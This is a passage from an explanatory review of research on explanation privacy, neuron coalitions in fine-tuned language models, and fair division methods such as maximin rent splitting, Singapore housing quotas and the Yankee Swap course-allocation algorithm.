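Attacks on LIME and on SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a record, did no better than guessing. The evidence on LIME is weak, because the authors had to use much smaller samples, and at that size even the gradient attack failed on the shopping data. They also doubted that this privacy was an advantage, because both methods query the model on unnatural inputs and may leak little only because they miss what the model has memorised.

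Explanations that show users the most influential training records are much riskier. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost an entire dataset when records had many inputs, and members of minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence. The team also cites researchers who copied a model using gradients and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the decision.

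### Coalitions of neurons

*RankSHAP* (2024) is the first version of the 2025 paper that adapted the Shapley value to search rankings. In its tests, the resulting attributions scored well above random ones.

In *Hedonic Neurons* (2025, published in 2026), Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues instead looked for groups of neurons inside the model. They used hedonic games, which are cooperative games in which players care only about who else is in their group. A division into groups is stable if no set of players would all rather form a new group. Neurons have no preferences, but the researchers reason that training keeps neurons that are useful in combination, so they treat each neuron as preferring the partners it works best with.

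They studied three small open language models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, after fine-tuning them to score how well a document matches a search query. They measured the affinity between two neurons in two ways. The activity-based affinity is high if the neurons are active at the same time but affect the model in different directions. The removal-based affinity is

φᵢⱼ = (loss from removing both) − (loss from removing i) − (loss from removing j),

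where "loss" is the average fall in the score computed at that layer, and removing a neuron means undoing its fine-tuning.

The paper describes a positive affinity as cooperation and a negative one as redundancy, but the formula gives the opposite. Two neurons that can replace each other are like income and education in the loan example. Removing either one alone does no damage, but removing both does, so their affinity is positive. If two neurons work only as a pair, removing one does as much damage as removing both, so their affinity is negative. Unless the code reverses the sign, this method groups neurons that can replace each other.

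A neuron's satisfaction with a group is its average affinity with its three best partners there. To find stable groups, the authors used an algorithm from earlier work by Sliwinski and Zick:

1. Sample many groups of 2 to 10 neurons.
2. For each neuron, find the sampled group it likes best and draw arrows to its favourite partners in that group.
3. Find a set of neurons that are all linked by arrows, with no arrow leaving the set.
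4. Make this set a coalition, remove it, and repeat with the remaining neurons.

With enough samples, probably at most 10% of groups drawn in the same way would break away. But the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of neurons, so a layer with more than 14,000 neurons needs billions. The experiments used 800,000 at a time, so the case for the method rests on their results rather than on this guarantee.

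The authors removed one coalition at a time and measured how much ranking quality fell on new queries. The fine-tuned models scored about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the authors formed the groups | LLaMA | Mistral | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with matching sizes | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| K-means clustering | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
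| Stable groups, activity-based | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Stable groups, removal-based | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The random groups had the same sizes, so size alone does not explain the difference. The removal-based groups had an advantage, because the authors both chose and tested them by removing neurons. The activity-based groups had no such advantage, but removing one still did more than twice the damage of removing a cluster. The groups' activity also tracked familiar search statistics, such as the share of query words that appear in the document. For the removal-based groups in the ranking task, the best-matching statistic accounted for 63% to 67% of the variation in a group's activity, compared with 13% to 18% for clusters.

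The researchers then followed the groups from layer to layer. Typically 60% to 75% had no counterpart in the next layer, many others split, and almost none merged. They took this as a sign that later layers mostly filter features rather than combine them. But the method compares only neighbouring layers, so it probably misses some groups that persist, since a neuron can also affect much later layers directly.

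The method considers only pairs of neurons and leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. It also puts each neuron in exactly one group, although neurons in early layers often serve several features at once. The authors plan to allow overlapping coalitions, the subject of Zick's doctoral work.

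## Dividing rooms, courses and reviewers fairly

Most of Zick's work on fair division concerns indivisible items, such as rooms or seats in a course, which people can't split the way they split money. The usual test of fairness is envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. Formally, vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xⱼ) for every two people i and j, where Xᵢ is the bundle i receives and vᵢ(S) is what a bundle S is worth to i.

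When two people want the same single item, whoever goes without it will envy the other. Researchers have therefore defined weaker forms of envy-freeness. A division is envy-free up to one item (EF1) if removing some item from the envied bundle ends the envy. It is envy-free up to any item (EFX) if the envy ends no matter which item is removed. Flatmates can also avoid envy by having whoever gets the worse room pay less.

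### Splitting the rent

*Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (Gal, Mash and colleagues, 2017) asks how flatmates should choose among envy-free rents. Each flatmate i states a value v(i, j) for each room j, and these values add up to the total rent. If flatmate i gets room j at price p(j), they gain v(i, j) − p(j). Rents are envy-free if nobody would gain more from another room at its price.

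Envy-free rents always exist in this model, but some look very unfair. Suppose three flatmates each value a different room at $3,000, which is the whole rent, and the other rooms at nothing. One of them could pay the full $3,000 while the others live for free. The one who pays gains nothing, but would gain nothing from the other rooms either, so there is no envy. Gal and colleagues recommended the maximin solution, which makes the worst-off flatmate's gain as large as envy-freeness allows. In this example, everyone would pay $1,000.

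The algorithm first assigns the rooms so that the flatmates' values for their own rooms have the highest possible total. Every envy-free solution has this property. If σ is the assignment and π is any other, envy-freeness requires

v(i, σ(i)) − p(σ(i)) ≥ v(i, π(i)) − p(π(i)) for every flatmate i.

When these inequalities are added up, the prices on each side sum to the total rent and cancel, so σ has at least as high a total value as π. If the two totals are equal, each inequality must be an equality, and every flatmate gains the same under either assignment. The algorithm can therefore start from any assignment with the highest total. It then finds the prices with a linear programme:

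maximise R, subject to
v(i, σ(i)) − p(σ(i)) ≥ R for every i,
v(i, σ(i)) − p(σ(i)) ≥ v(i, j) − p(j) for every i and j,
Σⱼ p(j) = total rent.

Three real flatmates with a rent of $2,935 submitted the values below, shown in rounded dollars. Each flatmate gets the room with the same number as theirs.

| | Flatmate 1 | Flatmate 2 | Flatmate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of room 1 | 2,227 | 258 | 1,000 |
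| Value of room 2 | 708 | 1,378 | 1,000 |
| Value of room 3 | 0 | 1,299 | 935 |
| Maximin rent | 1,813 | 600 | 521 |
| Gain | 414 | 778 | 414 |
| Another envy-free rent | 1,571 | 722 | 643 |
| Gain | 656 | 656 | 292 |

Flatmate 2 gains the most under the maximin rent, but already likes flatmate 3's room at its price as much as their own. Charging flatmate 2 more to lower both of the other rents would therefore make them envy flatmate 3. The gap between the largest and smallest gains is $364 under both rents in the table. Gal and colleagues proved that the maximin solution always makes this gap as small as envy-freeness allows. However, as the table shows, a solution with the smallest gap can still leave the worst-off flatmate with less than they could have had.

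The flatmates had used Spliddit, a not-for-profit fair division website that adopted the maximin method in April 2015. The researchers compared the method with an arbitrary envy-free solution on 1,303 problems from the site, each with two to four flatmates. On average, the maximin method narrowed the gap by 9% of the total rent and raised the worst-off flatmate's gain by 4% of the rent.

They also invited 344 Spliddit users to rate both solutions for their own flat, and 46 took part. Both solutions assigned the same rooms. The researchers slightly altered the other tenants' values to protect their privacy. For one user, the arbitrary solution gave the three flatmates gains of $21, $186 and $825, while the maximin solution gave each $344. Participants rated the maximin solution significantly higher, both for their own share and for fairness to the others. The sample was small and self-selected,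 and the study did not test whether people would prefer the maximin solution to a cruder rule, such as paying by floor area.

People can gain by lying about their values. With two flatmates, the maximin price of a room is the average of their values for it. Suppose the rent is $1,000, and Ana values a room at $1,000 while Ben values it at $500. Ana gets it for $750, but if she claimed to value it at only $600, she would pay $550. No envy-free method can rule out such gains. Gal and colleagues thought this mattered little in practice, because a good lie requires knowing the others' values. But flatmates may know each other well enough to guess them.

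The model also ignores what people can afford. *Fair Rent Division* (2025) adds limits on what each person can pay for each room.

### Ethnic quotas in Singapore's public housing

Singapore's government sells new flats at subsidised prices, and a lottery decides who chooses first. Since 1989, the government has limited the share of flats in each block that each ethnic group may own, to prevent ethnic enclaves. In *The Price of Diversity in Assignment Problems*, Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) studied how much worse off these quotas leave buyers. They used limits of 87% for Chinese households, 25% for Malay households and 15% for Indian and other households. In a block of 100 flats, a Chinese applicant who is 90th in line cannot buy if 87 Chinese households have already bought there, even though some flats are still unsold.

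In their model, each applicant has a utility for each flat and receives at most one. A planner who knows all the utilities maximises their total while respecting the quotas. Computers can solve this problem quickly without quotas, but the quotas make it NP-hard. A fast algorithm guarantees at least half of the maximum total utility.

The price of diversity is the highest total utility possible without quotas divided by the highest possible with them, so a value of 1 means no loss. It is at most 1 divided by the smallest quota, or 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 in Singapore. This is because we can start from the best assignment without quotas and, wherever a group exceeds its quota in a block, take flats from the members who value theirs least. A group with a 15% quota then keeps at least 15% of its utility.

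That worst case requires almost all of the benefit to go to one small group. If the groups would be equally well off on average without quotas, the bound falls to

1 / (0.87 × 0.741 + 0.25 × 0.134 + 0.15 × 0.125) ≈ 1.43,

where the second number in each product is the group's share of the population. The quotas then preserve at least 70% of the total.

The researchers ran simulations with 1,350 real flats in nine developments but had to invent the applicants' preferences. The quotas caused almost no loss when applicants wanted to live near randomly chosen places, wanted flats that suited their budgets, or accepted any development near an area they liked. The loss was larger when everyone in an ethnic group wanted to live in the same place.

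The lottery often reduced the total more than the quotas did. With as many applicants as flats, the lottery achieved at least 84% of the best total possible without quotas when preferences depended on distance from random places. With 3,000 applicants, that share fell to 65% in one setting. When preferences depended on price, it fell as low as 35%, although the quotas barely reduced the total.

These figures do not measure the actual loss in Singapore, because nobody surveyed the buyers. Benabbou and colleagues expected buyers' real preferences to be linked to ethnicity, but less strongly than in their least favourable simulation. They also left out resale quotas, which can prevent an owner from selling to a willing buyer of another ethnic group.

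### Yankee Swap

The housing model gives each household one flat, but students take several courses, and the value of one course can depend on the others. Zick and his collaborators therefore turned to matroid rank valuations. An empty bundle is worth 0, and each extra item g adds either 0 or 1. An item also never adds more to a larger bundle: if T contains every item in S, then

v(S + g) − v(S) ≥ v(T + g) − v(T).

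A student who wants any three of five courses has such a valuation. The first three of those courses the student receives add 1 each, and any others add nothing.

*Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* (2020), from Zick's Singapore group, showed that a fast algorithm can find an EF1 division with the highest possible total value for these preferences. In 2021 Moshe Babaioff, Tomer Ezra and Uriel Feige obtained stronger guarantees, but their algorithm was complicated and its running time grew with the sixth power of the number of people. In *Yankee Swap* (2022), Viswanathan and Zick presented a much simpler and faster method, which they named after a party game in which guests can take each other's presents.

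The algorithm starts with every item free and a priority order for breaking ties. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the person with the fewest items among those still playing.
2. Look for a free item that this person can use, or one whose owner can replace it without loss. The owner may take the replacement from someone else, as long as the chain ends in a free item.
3. Carry out the swaps. If no such chain exists, the person stops playing.

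Suppose X wants a, b and c, Y wants only a, and X has priority. X takes a. Y now has fewer items, so Y takes a from X, who takes b instead. They are now tied at one item each, so X, who has priority, takes c. X ends with b and c, Y ends with a, and neither envies the other.

In a round robin, where people take turns picking unclaimed items, X could take a first and later take b and c, leaving Y with nothing. That division is EF1 because removing a from X's bundle ends Y's envy, but it is not EFX because Y still envies X if b is removed instead.

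To find a chain, the algorithm draws an arrow from one item to another whenever the first item's owner could exchange it for the second without loss. It then looks for the shortest path that starts at an item the chosen person can use and ends at a free item. A longer path could fail because it may include two swaps by the same person that work separately but not together.

The proof compares the result with an ideal division that Babaioff and his co-authors had shown to exist. Suppose the algorithm drops Y when Y has fewer items than in the ideal division. Y's ideal bundle then contains an item that Y can still use. If someone else holds it, that person can replace it with an item from their own ideal bundle, and so on. Each swap brings the division closer to the ideal one, so the chain must end. Nobody yet has more items than in the ideal division, so the chain can only end in a free item.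 Y therefore had a valid chain, and the algorithm would not have dropped Y.

For every number k, the k worst-off people receive at least as much in total as the k worst-off people would in any other division. The worst-off person therefore does as well as possible (k = 1), and the total value is as high as possible (k equal to the number of people). The division is also envy-free up to any item (EFX). Each person gets at least half of their maximin share, the most they could secure by dividing the items into one bundle per person and receiving the worst bundle.

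Viswanathan and Zick proved in *A General Framework for Fair Allocation under Matroid Rank Valuations* (2022) that lying does not help students either. Suppose a student lies and gets three useful courses. The student would get the same three by claiming to want only those, and truthfully adding the other courses they want never reduces the number they receive. An honest student therefore gets at least three.

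All these guarantees depend on matroid rank valuations. In particular, a student cannot tell the algorithm that one course matters more than another.

### Testing it on courses

Bissias, Cousins and colleagues tested Yankee Swap on the 96 computer science course sections that UMass Amherst offered in autumn 2024 (*Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms*, 2025). In a survey, students rated courses from 1 to 7, or 8 if their programme required the course. The survey drew 1,065 responses, and the 700 usable ones represented about 30% of the department's 2,308 students. The researchers generated artificial students with similar preferences to make up the rest. For the algorithms, they counted each student's highest-rated courses as wanted and all the others as unwanted.

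They compared Yankee Swap with round robin and with serial dictatorship, the university's existing system, in which senior students choose all their courses first. In full-size simulations, serial dictatorship left about 110 students without any course they wanted, and round robin left about 40. Yankee Swap left none and gave most students three or four courses.

A fourth method used integer programming to maximise the total number of wanted seats assigned, but it was too slow for more than 500 students. In a smaller test with 471 students, Yankee Swap filled as many seats as the integer program and gave everyone at least one wanted course, while serial dictatorship left an average of 23 students with none.

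Yankee Swap was fast enough for the full department partly because the researchers treated all seats in a course as copies of one item. This gave the algorithm about 100 items to search instead of more than 7,000. Students took about 90% of the seats without any swaps, so the remaining 10% account for much of the improvement over round robin.

Timetable clashes can break the assumption behind the theorems. Suppose a student wants courses A, B and C, and B clashes with both A and C, but A and C do not clash. Adding C to B gains nothing, since the student can attend only one of them. Adding C to A and B gains 1, since the student can drop B and attend the other two. C therefore adds more value to the larger bundle, which cannot happen under a matroid rank valuation.

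This rarely happens at UMass, because most classes use standard time slots. If A and C both clash with B, they usually share its slot, so they also clash with each other. The timetable therefore comes close to meeting the theorems' assumption, although the theorems do not strictly cover it. The algorithm performed well in the simulations.

A bigger weakness is that the tests counted all wanted courses equally, so a course a student needed to graduate counted no more than an interesting elective. The results show that Yankee Swap spreads wanted seats more evenly, but not that students get the courses that matter most to them. Serial dictatorship also has a practical advantage, as university officials pointed out to the researchers, because students know their timetable as soon as they finish choosing and don't have to report all their preferences.

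In 2022 Viswanathan and Zick wrote that they were working with the UMass registrar to put Yankee Swap into use. In February 2025 the university still used serial dictatorship, and Bissias and colleagues did not report that any other university had adopted Yankee Swap. The Wharton business school uses a fair division system, Course Match, which lets students express how much they value courses and pairs of courses. But it comes with a 12-page manual, and Bissias and colleagues could not include it in their tests because no public version existed.

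### Reviewers and recent work

Conferences face a similar problem when they assign reviewers to papers. *I Will Have Order!*, a 2022 paper by Payan and Zick, is about choosing the order in which papers pick reviewers. The order can affect how well reviewers and papers match overall. Suppose reviewer R scores 10 for both papers P and Q, while reviewer S scores 9 for P and 1 for Q. If P picks first and takes R, Q is left with S and the total score is 11, compared with 19 if Q picks first.

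Such scores are estimates, because nobody knows in advance how well a reviewer will judge a paper. Lobo, Payan, Cousins and Zick addressed this kind of uncertainty in *Fair and Welfare-Efficient Constrained Multi-Matchings Under Uncertainty* (2024). The assignment with the best estimated score may be poor if the estimates are wrong, so a cautious organiser may prefer one with a slightly lower but more certain score.

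Zick's CAREER grant covers courses and reviewers, and UMass Amherst also mentions disaster aid and work shifts. When assigning shifts, an employer wants to use staff efficiently without overloading some of them.

Other recent papers extend the theory behind Yankee Swap. *Multilevel Fair Allocation with Matroid-Rank Preferences* (2025) and *Delegated Fair Division* (2026) concern allocation at more than one level, for example when groups receive items and pass them on to their members. *Fair Allocation with Dichotomous Preferences over Item Complements* (2026) deals with items that are more useful together, such as a lecture course and its laboratory class. If the laboratory class is worth 0 by itself but can add 1 to a bundle that includes the lectures, Yankee Swap's guarantees do not apply.
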